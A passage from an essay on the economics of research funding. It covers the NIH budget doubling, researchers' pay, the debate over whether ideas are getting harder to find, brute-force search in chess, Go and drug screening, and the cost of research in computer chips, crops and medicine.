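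Goolsbee tested this with pay data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. He found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not get similar rises. This makes it less likely that pay was going up for all engineers.

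He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. He also argued that government funding hurts private research, because companies without government money, such as a computer manufacturer, must pay their engineers more when the government competes for them.

Freeman and Van Reenen accept the mechanism but think it has weakened. When the United States raised research spending after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the scientists it could hire were mostly American, and their salaries rose sharply. By the 1990s, laboratories could recruit worldwide, and much of the growth in postdocs during the doubling came from people born abroad. Higher pay is also useful if it persuades more students to become scientists, though the sponsor has to wait for them to finish their training.

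Prices during the doubling support this objection. The budget grew by 76 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices and by 66 per cent after adjusting for the prices that biomedical laboratories pay, so laboratory prices rose only about 6 per cent more than consumer prices. Laboratories could hire postdocs easily enough, so the main shortage was probably of scientists ready to run a laboratory and of permanent posts for them.

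How much a surge loses to higher pay depends on the elasticity of supply, written ε (epsilon), which is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1 per cent. Suppose that a field spends its whole budget on pay and that ε stays constant. If the budget grows by a factor of B, then

pay grows by a factor of B^(1/(1+ε)), and effort by a factor of B^(ε/(1+ε))

The table applies this to a tenfold budget and a task that would have taken ten years, with the duplication penalty λ at 0.5.

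| Elasticity of supply (ε) | Pay multiplied by | Effort multiplied by | The task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.6 years |
| 2.3 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 years |
| No limit | 1 | 10 | 3.2 years |

If pay doubles, the task costs the sponsor 45 times the old annual budget instead of 32 times. An economist who divided spending by the general wage would then conclude that researchers had become half as productive.

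A single employer can recruit researchers much more easily than a whole field can. The economist Lehr estimates that a firm that cut its inventors' pay by 10 per cent would lose about 26 per cent of them. If inventors respond as strongly to a raise, a firm could hire 10 per cent more of them by paying about 4 per cent more. But many of them would come from other firms, so one AI laboratory can grow quickly by outbidding its rivals while the field gains few people.

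### The price of a change of subject

A surge in funding for one goal could also draw scientists from neighbouring subjects. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money this takes, using NIH competitions that set aside funds, usually $2 million to $3 million each, for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the topic and looked at who applied. If scientists with distant interests apply only when the likely reward is large, their choices can be used to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change topics.

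Myers (2019) wrote in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in exchange for changing the content of her work by 30 per cent, a shift that is common in the data. None of the NIH's common grants pays that much. An earlier draft put the cost of a small change of direction at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

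Shifting the research of a thousand scientists by 30 per cent, at $4 million each, would cost about $4 billion, or roughly a seventh of the NIH's 2003 budget. Most of that money would still pay for research. Myers also found that the scientists who applied for these targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

He then compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of the NIH's budget. Winners published more papers than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years. A sponsor who wants scientists to stay in a new field would probably have to fund them for much longer than a typical surge lasts.

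### Patents and drugs from NIH grants

Still, extra NIH money does seem to produce useful results eventually. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005. They looked for research areas that had received extra money by luck, because the NIH may spend more on areas that are already promising, which could bias a simple comparison of well-funded and poorly funded areas.

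The NIH's rules provide such cases. Each panel of scientists scores applications on one scientific topic, such as cell signalling, but each institute funds the applications that concern its own diseases. The institute ranks them by their positions within their panels and funds them in that order until its money runs out. Near the cutoff, an application's success depends partly on which other applications its panel happened to receive. An area with ten applications near the cutoff can expect five to win, so if seven win, it has received a windfall.

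The economists found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private firms. This estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from about zero to five. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015) reported 3.1 patents, based on a first draft, and a working paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) gave 2.3. A more precise but less strict method, which compared areas over time without relying on luck, gave 3.2.

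They counted every private patent in an area, including those that did not cite NIH research. The total rose, which would not have happened if public money had merely replaced private money. This is some evidence against Goolsbee's claim that government spending displaces private research. But their method compares one research area with another, so it would miss a rise in researchers' pay that made research more expensive in every area.

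Few of the patents led to drugs. An extra $10 million in NIH grants produced about 0.054 patents on approved drugs, and each drug has about eight patents, so one more drug takes roughly $1.5 billion of NIH money. To value the drugs, the economists used an earlier study's estimate that drugs approved between 1990 and 1994 had average lifetime sales of $3.47 billion. This implies about $23 million in sales for every $10 million in grants. Other ways of matching patents to drugs gave between $14 million and $28 million. These figures don't subtract what the companies spent on developing the drugs or include the benefit to patients beyond the price.

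More than half of the extra patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for. This is good for medicine in general but less helpful to a sponsor who wants one particular cure.

The results also took a long time to appear. Among grants from 1980 to 1985, only a fifth produced research that a patent cited within ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was on course to reach almost two fifths. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5 per cent of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug. Freeman and Van Reenen wrote about five years after the doubling ended, too early to see most of its effects on medicine, although the resulting papers should have appeared sooner.

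The study does not show what happens when the government doubles the whole budget. Windfall money went to scientists who had already written a good proposal and usually had a laboratory, so it could buy research almost at once. There were many such scientists in 2003, when the NIH rejected more than 14,000 applications for new R01 projects, some of them resubmissions. Research at that margin was input-limited. But a larger surge would use up the good proposals waiting for funding, and the NIH would then have to rely on people who still needed training or had to change subject.

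Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied all significant changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five major federal agencies. They found that increases outside defence raised innovation and business productivity in the long run, with estimated returns of 140 to 210 per cent. Sudden increases can therefore bring high returns, though gradual ones might have brought higher ones.

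### A surge compared with steady growth

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that gradual growth would have done more than the sudden doubling. They reason that opening five laboratories at once probably causes more than five times the disruption of opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number opened each year, opening the same number over five years causes twice as much disruption as opening them over ten. They accept that a sudden rise would be better if most research spending went on large one-off costs, but think this is unlikely.

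Results from the idea production function are more mixed. Suppose a sponsor can spend 20 times its old annual budget over ten years. One plan triples the budget for five years and then returns it to its old level. The other raises the budget in equal annual steps from 1.1 to 2.9 times its old level. The table shows how many years of progress at the old pace each plan achieves, with λ at 0.5.

| | After 5 years | After 7 years | After 10 years |
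|---|---|---|---|
| Surge, with pay unchanged | 8.7 | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| Surge, with pay up by half while it lasts | 7.1 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Steady growth, with pay unchanged | 6.1 | 9.1 | 14.0 |

If the surge raises pay by half and steady growth doesn't, the surge is ahead for the first seven years and behind afterwards. It therefore suits a goal that researchers could reach within a few years, as the atomic bomb turned out to be. Steady growth suits basic medical research, where a grant may take twenty years to lead to a drug.

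The calculation leaves out the people who train during a surge. Someone who began a doctorate in 1998, when the NIH budget started to rise, would typically have finished around 2004, just as the growth stopped. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant, which universities would save to keep laboratories going when budgets level off.

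## Computer chips and the rising research cost of steady progress

The NIH budget rose for five years and then stopped rising, but chip makers have raised their research spending for decades, and their products have improved at a steady rate for most of that time. People usually describe that rate with Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, under which the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues made chips the leading example in their study of whether ideas are getting harder to find.

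### Eighteen times as many researchers

For chips, research productivity is the yearly percentage growth in the number of transistors divided by research effort, S. Doubling every two years means growing by about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and the economists treated that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. To estimate S, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the wage of educated workers. They counted only part of the spending of conglomerates such as IBM, based on how many of the company's patents concerned semiconductors.

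Research effort rose 18-fold over those 43 years while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8 per cent a year. Chip companies had to double their research effort about every ten years to keep improving at the same pace.

Estimates of the fall in research productivity range from 8 to 26 times, depending on which spending counts as relevant research. In a preliminary draft of January 2017, Bloom and colleagues had estimated that the number of researchers rose more than 75-fold. Intel's own figures give a fall in productivity of 347 times, but this mostly reflects the company's growth, since Intel was new in 1971 and did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research. Even if productivity fell only 8 times, research effort had to double about every 14 years to keep progress steady.

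The idea production function gives a rough estimate of what the extra money bought. If chip companies had kept their research effort at its 1971 level, and if the duplication penalty λ is 1, growth in transistor counts would have slowed from 35 per cent a year to about 9 per cent by 2014. Chips in 2014 would have had roughly a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of about three million times as many, and would have resembled the real chips of 1991. With λ at 0.5, they would have resembled those of about 1998. On these assumptions, rising spending put the industry 16 to 23 years ahead.

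The extra researchers were probably needed to keep chips improving at a steady rate, though the data can't prove it. The growth rate never rose, so the record would look the same if they had contributed nothing. But chip companies were spending their own money in a competitive business, and a company that could have kept up with only its 1971 research staff would have had much lower costs than its rivals. It is hard to believe that all of them missed this for forty years.

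### Seeds, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise for other fields. The table gives some of their results.

| Field and period | Measure of progress | Effort multiplied by | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 18 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 23 | −9.9% | 7 |
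| Corn, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 5.3 | −6.2% | 11 |
| Cotton, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 1.7 | +1.3% | (rising) |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Number approved | 9 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Cancer, counting clinical trials, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14 | −5.1% | 14 |
| Cancer, counting all papers, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 3.5 | −0.6% | 116 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | Total factor productivity | 23 | −5.1% | 14 |

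Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Its growth has slowed somewhat since the 1930s, so research productivity in the whole economy fell by a factor of 41, more than research effort rose.

Crops suit this kind of measurement because, as the economist Clancy points out, an ear of corn is much the same product today as it was fifty years ago. The results still depend on which research is counted. When the economists included work on pesticides and weedkillers, research productivity in cotton went up.

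The medical figures are weaker. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by counting scientific papers, and a paper may report on fifty patients or five thousand. They also calculated cancer mortality from five-year survival, which can rise just because doctors find tumours earlier. By these imperfect measures, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Research productivity in cancer had been rising in the decade before 1985, so a field can apparently become easier for a while before it becomes harder.

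The version published in 2020 reaches the same conclusion as the 2017 draft. In the draft's summary table, research productivity in the whole economy fell by 5.3 per cent a year, while the later calculations imply 5.1. The published version also covers the overall productivity of the chip industry and of farming, where the economists had previously looked only at transistor counts and crop yields. For the chip industry's productivity, they assumed that research takes five years to have an effect. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports falls of 4 to 5 per cent a year for chip manufacturing and 2 to 3 per cent for American farming, using wage measures that make the falls look smaller. According to Nintil, a blog on science and economics, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States.

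### A rising price is different from a missing idea

Engineers needed many new ideas to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, and they found them roughly on schedule as long as companies paid for more people and equipment. This suggests that the field was not running out of ideas, although the study's title makes its results easy to read that way. By the definitions used here, the industry was input-limited throughout, even though the same inputs produced less progress each year.

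A fall in research productivity doesn't by itself show that a field is missing an idea, because research productivity is growth divided by research effort. It falls by a factor of 18 if effort rises 18-fold and growth stays the same, but also if effort stays the same and growth falls to an eighteenth of its earlier rate. More spending sustained growth in the first case and hasn't been tried in the second. Evidence for a missing idea would be growth that almost stops despite a large rise in effort.

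The number that Bloom and colleagues call β (beta) is a better guide to how quickly the research cost rises. It is the percentage by which research productivity falls when the technology improves by 1 per cent. When λ is 1, β equals 1 minus the difficulty parameter φ. For chips β is only about 0.2, because research productivity fell by 7 per cent a year while the number of transistors grew by 35 per cent. It is about 3 for the whole economy and 7.2 for corn, counting only seed research. Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of the fields for which the economists calculated β. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the chips improved so fast. The economists argue that because computers are useful almost everywhere, demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the rising research cost.

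The value of β determines how long a funding surge speeds up growth. If a sponsor multiplies research effort by ten and keeps it there, the extra growth wears off once the technology has improved by a factor of 10^(1/β). That happens when productivity has slightly more than doubled for the whole economy, after a 40 per cent improvement in yield for corn, and only after a 100,000-fold increase in transistors for chips. Nobody has tried a sudden tenfold increase in chip research, and it would run into the same shortages of people that the NIH did. But if the estimates of β are anywhere near right, a surge would keep speeding up progress for much longer in chips than in corn.

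### Percentages, transistors and bushels

The results also depend on using constant percentage gains as the benchmark. An economist asked why that should be the benchmark in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the 2017 draft. Bloom and colleagues call it a convenient definition and say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make the most detailed version of this criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Chips gained 1,155,546 times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers. From the same transistor counts, research productivity rose by a factor of 64,197 if an idea is whatever adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell by a factor of 18 if an idea is whatever adds a fixed percentage.

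Both figures are correct, and both fit a φ of 0.8. Past progress made it easier to add another transistor, because φ is above zero, but harder to add another 35 per cent, because φ is below one. Either description gives a sponsor the same forecast of how long a particular chip would take on a particular budget.

Corn shows how the choice of unit can mislead in the other direction. Suppose an acre yields 60 bushels and farmers gain another 1.5 bushels every year. The first gain is 2.5 per cent. Sixty years later the acre yields 150 bushels, and the same gain is only 1 per cent. Research productivity measured in percentages would have fallen by a factor of 2.5, even if the same number of researchers had added the same 1.5 bushels every year.

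Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields in the economists' data grew in roughly a straight line, but this explains only a small part of the result for corn. Research productivity in corn seed fell by a factor of 52, of which a factor of 23 came from the rise in effort and only about 2.3 from slower percentage growth. If yields rose by the same number of bushels each year, productivity in bushels per researcher still fell by a factor of about 23, or about 5 if research on crop protection is included. Changing the unit reverses the result for chips but not for corn.

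Guzey and colleagues also object that the economists change their definition for medicine. There the economists count years of life gained instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research productivity would have risen by a factor of 1.2 from 1975 to 2006 under another definition, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. They argue that if researchers choose the unit to match the historical trend, the output of ideas will look constant, and the measured fall in productivity will only reflect the rise in spending.

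I think this criticism is mostly right about the word "ideas", because the numbers don't show that inventors have fewer good ideas left to find. They do show how much more effort companies now devote to keeping up a familiar rate of progress, which is still useful to a sponsor who wants that rate to continue.

A study of one technology also cannot show whether something better is about to replace it. Guzey and colleagues imagine economists a century or two ago studying mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes. Those economists could not have predicted the transistor from the rising cost of improving vacuum tubes. Bloom and colleagues accept that individual technologies slow down, and they study the whole economy partly to find out whether new fields make up for it. But then they have to rely on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues reject as a measure of innovation. Bloom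 and colleagues concede that it can also change when workers and capital move between firms.

An essay from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviews the debate and finds considerable agreement that a constant research effort has not usually produced constant percentage improvements. The disagreement is mostly about what that means.

### More patents, less growth

Other critics have tried to count ideas directly. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They found that average patents per unit of research input had increased, and that patents responded to extra research at least as strongly as before. Firms that increased their patents still raised their output per worker by about as much as in earlier decades. The decline was in the part of firms' growth unrelated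 to patents.

The magazine Asterisk gives figures from the 2025 version of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 per cent since 1977, but it varied too much for the economists to be sure of the increase. They also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. Yet the average patent's stock market value had fallen. The Asterisk essay argues that this is because productive firms no longer take customers from weaker ones as easily as they used to.

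Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a company can file several for one invention, and the number of breakthroughs may reflect how many later inventors entered fields such as computing. Weak competition also can't easily explain why doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to take 18 times as many researchers, because that number doesn't depend on how well the chip sells.

Some of the disagreement comes from which decades are compared. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the whole economy fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, the period that the patent data cover best. The two groups therefore disagree less about recent decades than their papers' titles suggest.

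Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They found that the return on an extra dollar of research had risen sharply, as had the response of a firm's productivity to research. Their explanation for why the economy had not grown faster is that research now loses its value sooner, because rivals' inventions replace a firm's own.

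If they are right, a firm has good reasons to spend more on research even when the economy gains little from it. Suppose a firm's research raises its productivity by 10 per cent, but its rivals' new products soon wipe out 8 per cent. The firm must keep spending to avoid falling behind, so its accounts will show a high return on research. A government subsidy for the whole industry would speed up the rivals too. Products would still improve, but the profits of individual firms would overstate how much faster the industry was moving.

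### Why each step costs more

Economists have proposed several reasons for the rising cost, and each has different consequences for a funding surge.

Researchers may have made the easy discoveries first. If so, the cost of the next advance depends on how far the field has already come, and waiting doesn't lower it unless advances in another field reduce it. A surge in funding then brings the result sooner at little extra cost, apart from duplicated work, but the sponsor has to spend still more to keep up the faster pace.

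Benjamin Jones (2009) blamed a growing burden of knowledge, meaning that the more people already know, the more a newcomer must learn before reaching the edge of a field. According to Bloom and colleagues' summary of his evidence, inventors were receiving their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. The rising age at which scientists win a first NIH grant fits this, although competition for grants could also explain it. A surge in funding can do little about this burden in its first years, before newcomers finish their training. A sponsor who expected this problem would pay for training well before the main funding increase and plan for larger teams.

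The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that, as research expanded, it drew in people with less talent for it. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by wages, which corrects for this only if employers pay less able researchers proportionately less. They also worried that college graduates had become less able on average as more people went to college, which would distort the wage they divide by. When they allowed for this by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth, research productivity fell by 4.1 per cent a year instead of 5.1 in the whole economy, and by 5.8 per cent instead of 6.8 in chips. A fall in ability of this size could therefore explain part of the decline but not most of it.

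Less able recruits are a bigger problem for a surge than for slow growth, because a sponsor in a hurry must hire whoever is available. If staff grew tenfold but average productivity fell by half, effort would rise only fivefold, the same loss as if everyone's pay had doubled on a fixed budget.

Some of the extra spending may also be waste that sponsors could reduce. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues cite work by Akcigit and Liu suggesting that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. Their 2017 draft also mentions that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position. Giving every company more money would probably fund more of both. A sponsor could prevent some of the repetition at little cost by requiring the companies it funds to publish their failures.

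## Search in place of insight in chess, Go and drug screening

Drug companies hit so many dead ends partly because much of their work is trying one compound after another. Researchers who don't understand a problem well enough to work out the answer can still test a very large number of candidates, an approach called brute-force search. A sponsor can pay for more tries even in a field where money can't buy the missing idea.

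### When trying everything works

A thief can open a three-digit combination lock by trying its 1,000 settings in turn, because one of them is right and he knows at once when he has found it. Most problems are harder to search. The candidates have to include a solution, so a company gains nothing by testing its library of compounds faster if none of them can treat the disease. The searcher also needs a verifier, a cheap, reliable test of whether a candidate works. And the chance that a single try succeeds can't be too small for the number of tries the sponsor can pay for. It is just as easy to tell when a twenty-digit lock opens, but trying every setting at a billion a second would take about 3,200 years.

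If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is Scherer's formula for parallel projects, with thousands of tries instead of five. The table shows how much the result depends on p.

| Chance per try | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
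| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a sponsor who pays for 10,000 tries instead of 1,000 raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to about 63%. If each try has a 1 in a billion chance, the same money raises the overall chance only from one in a million to one in 100,000, and the field looks limited by ideas.

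An idea can substitute for a bigger budget. If chemists learn something that rules out 99 per cent of the candidates without losing any good ones, each test is a hundred times as likely to succeed, which helps as much as a hundredfold increase in testing. As with Scherer's parallel routes, attempts that share a flaw fail together, for instance when every compound in a library is meant to block a protein that has nothing to do with the disease.

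### The best of many draws

A searcher often wants the best candidate available, such as the strongest alloy, without a fixed target. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats each candidate as a random draw from a distribution of quality. He shows that after K draws the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in K, whatever the shape of the distribution. So someone who goes from a thousand draws to a million will almost certainly find a better candidate.

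How much the best result improves with more draws depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which describes how rare very good candidates are. With an exponential tail, each equal step up in quality makes candidates rarer by the same factor, and the best of K draws grows in proportion to log K. Going from a thousand draws to a million then roughly doubles the best result. With a Pareto tail, the chance of exceeding a quality x is x^(−β), so very good candidates are much more common and the best of K draws grows as K^(1/β). If β is 2, the same increase in draws multiplies the best result by about 32.

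The economist Samuel Kortum built a theory of economic growth on this idea in 1997. In his model, researchers draw new techniques at random, and people use only the best one found so far. If the tail is Pareto and the number of draws grows at a constant rate, productivity grows at that rate divided by β. The β that Bloom and colleagues estimated for different industries plays the same role in the equations, at least when λ is 1. In these terms, very good candidates are much rarer in corn seed, where β is high, than in chips, where it is low. This is only an analogy, because chip engineers don't pick designs at random.

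Kortum's theory needs the Pareto assumption, and Jones found it odd that economic growth should depend on it. His alternative builds on Martin Weitzman's 1998 point that new ideas are usually combinations of old ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, about a thousand for ten ingredients and a million for twenty. Weitzman concluded that there are so many possible combinations that growth depends on how fast people can work through them. Jones shows that if researchers evaluate every recipe their ingredients allow, and the number of ingredients grows at a constant percentage rate, an exponential tail is enough for steady growth. The best recipe improves with the logarithm of the number of recipes evaluated, which is proportional to N, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the best result.

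A hundred ingredients already allow about 10^30 recipes, too many to test one at a time, so researchers would have to dismiss nearly all of them untried. Jones repeats the economist George Akerlof's remark that most of the vast number of combinations must be like chicken ice cream. A cook knows chicken ice cream is a bad idea without making it, but a blind search lacks that sort of knowledge.

Jones also suggests telling the theories apart by counting valuable new ideas. In Kortum's theory, each one brings a large proportional gain, so a constant number a year should sustain growth, whereas in Jones's the gains are small and growth needs more of them every year. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all increased substantially, which fits Jones's theory, although patent counts are no more reliable here than in the argument over whether ideas are getting harder to find.

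### Chess and Deep Blue

In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how a computer could play chess. The program looks several moves ahead, gives each position it reaches a score, for example by counting the pieces, and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. The score is a rough verifier. It can be wrong about any one position, but a player with more pieces usually wins, and searching further ahead corrects many of the mistakes.

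From then on, faster computers played better chess. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76 per cent. Programmers commonly estimate that doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 70 points, with smaller gains at high speeds. At 60 points per doubling, a program would score about 59 per cent against a version half as fast, and about 97 per cent against one a thousand times slower. Strength rises with the logarithm of the number of positions searched, much as the best draw from a distribution with an exponential tail rises with the logarithm of the number of draws. Each doubling costs twice as much as the one before and adds about the same improvement or a little less.

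IBM paid for several doublings at once. Its computer Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second using hundreds of specially designed chips. Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996 and beat him by 3½–2½ in 1997. Sutton (2019) recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed. They had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they objected that "brute force" was not how people played.

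Human understanding also contributed to Deep Blue's victory. Between the two matches, IBM's team roughly doubled the machine's speed, which by the rule of thumb would add about 60 rating points. The scores in the two matches imply a gain nearer 180, though six games are far too few to measure it well. The team had also worked with grandmasters to improve the machine's scoring of positions, which took account of about 8,000 features of the board.

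Chess was input-limited, because the method was decades old and IBM's money bought computing speed that everyone else had to wait for. The money probably didn't bring the result forward by much more than a decade. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on an ordinary workstation, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while examining far fewer positions a second than Deep Blue had.

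### Go and the missing evaluation

The same method failed at Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. Part of the reason is that a typical position has about 250 possible moves, compared with about 35 in chess. A standard shortcut lets a program skip moves that can't affect its choice, which at best reduces the number of positions it must examine to roughly the square root. With that shortcut, a thousandfold increase in speed lets a chess program look almost four moves further ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and a Go program about two and a half.

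A bigger obstacle was that nobody could write a good way to score an unfinished game. All the stones are worth the same, and whether a group survives can depend on fights that finish fifty moves later. Without a decent score, a Go program gained little from looking further ahead. A Taiwanese businessman, Ing Chang-ki, offered a prize of more than $1 million for a program that could beat a junior professional. When the prize expired in 2000, no program had come close. A prize is different from a research budget, but computers had also become thousands of times faster since the first Go programs, and the programs still lost to good amateurs.

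The rules of Go determine the winner only once a game is finished, but a program can estimate who is ahead in any position by playing it out to the end many times with random moves and counting how often each side wins. In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom combined these random games with a search that spent more of them on the promising moves, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Within a few years programs could beat professionals who gave them a head start of several stones. The physicist Bernd Brügmann had tried random games in 1993 on a much slower computer, so faster computers were probably also necessary.

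The remaining gap closed when DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, replaced most of the guesswork with learning. Its program AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In chess, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, against about 60 million for Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

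AlphaZero also relied on a great deal of computing, but had shifted it from the match to the training. It trained for nine hours on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips and played 44 million games against itself, which made it much better at evaluating positions. The two approaches also work well together. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions while keeping the fast search, and the program became much stronger.

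Before 2006, computer Go seems to have been held back mainly by missing ideas, and a sponsor who bought a machine like Deep Blue for it would have gained little. After that, a company with enough chips and good engineers could go from strong amateur play to beating the best professionals within a decade.

### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error), draws a general rule from these cases. Researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but the improvement levels off, and the breakthrough comes later from general methods that can use much more computing. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He argues that general methods win because computing keeps getting cheaper. The amount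 available hardly changes over the few years of a typical project, so building in knowledge looks like the only way to improve, but far more computing becomes available over a slightly longer time.

He gives two more examples. In a speech-recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods that did more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features, such as edges, with neural networks that learn their own.

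Sutton writes about how researchers should spend their time while computing gets cheaper by itself, and he doesn't discuss what happens if a sponsor buys a great deal of it at once. Rosenberg's advice to study failures also applies here, because all four of Sutton's fields ended in success, and a list of successes can't show how many problems didn't yield to computing. In Go, Sutton says, the efforts to use human knowledge proved irrelevant "once search was applied effectively at scale", but it took researchers decades to find out how to apply search effectively.

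The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity has only moved, not gone away. People designed image-labelling networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, which would otherwise take far more computing to learn. They also choose the training method and label the data. He mentions an image network that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver would do this, he says, because people know that stop signs are red. In his view, collecting enough examples to teach a network about colour would be just another way for people to put in that knowledge.

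Brooks's other objections concern resources. Training was becoming too expensive for universities, computing power on a single chip was doubling more slowly, and the computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including the human effort.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less about network design than it seems. Sutton accepts that modern vision systems keep a few built-in assumptions, including the one Brooks describes, and objects to building in much more. Brooks was right that the most expensive work would move out of universities, but wrong to doubt that anyone could keep paying for it. Companies have spent far more on computing since 2019, and their AI models have kept improving. His point about ingenuity matters more for a sponsor, because if a search needs a few people who can design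 it well, the supply of those people can limit how fast a surge of money for computing produces results.

### Drug screening and the quality of the test

In chess and Go, the rules provide a perfect test of success. Drug companies have had to rely on much worse tests, and their record shows what happens when a field makes more attempts without improving its tests.

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall. In 2012 Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, and three colleagues named this trend "Eroom's Law", with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same decades, the tools for finding drugs improved. By the end of the 1990s, a chemist using combinatorial methods, which make many related molecules at once, could produce perhaps 800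 times as many compounds a year as a chemist in the early 1980s. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster.

In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues proposed several causes, including more cautious regulators, competition from effective older drugs, and what they called a bias towards basic research and brute force. Earlier researchers had tested fairly few compounds, but in animals and sometimes directly in patients. Companies then moved to testing huge libraries of compounds against single proteins, and overestimated how often a compound that acted on the protein would help a patient.

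Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a model to show how this could outweigh all the improvements in tools. In the model, every compound has a score in the laboratory test and a score in patients. The correlation between them, ρ (rho), measures how well the test predicts the result in patients. At ρ = 1 the test ranks compounds perfectly, and at ρ = 0 it is no better than chance.

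In a simplified version, both scores follow a bell curve and the company develops the compound with the best test result. That compound's expected quality in patients is then ρ times the expected highest of N test scores. The table gives this quality in standard deviations above the average compound.

| Correlation (ρ) | 10,000 compounds | 100,000 compounds | 1 million compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
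| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 2.63 | 2.92 |

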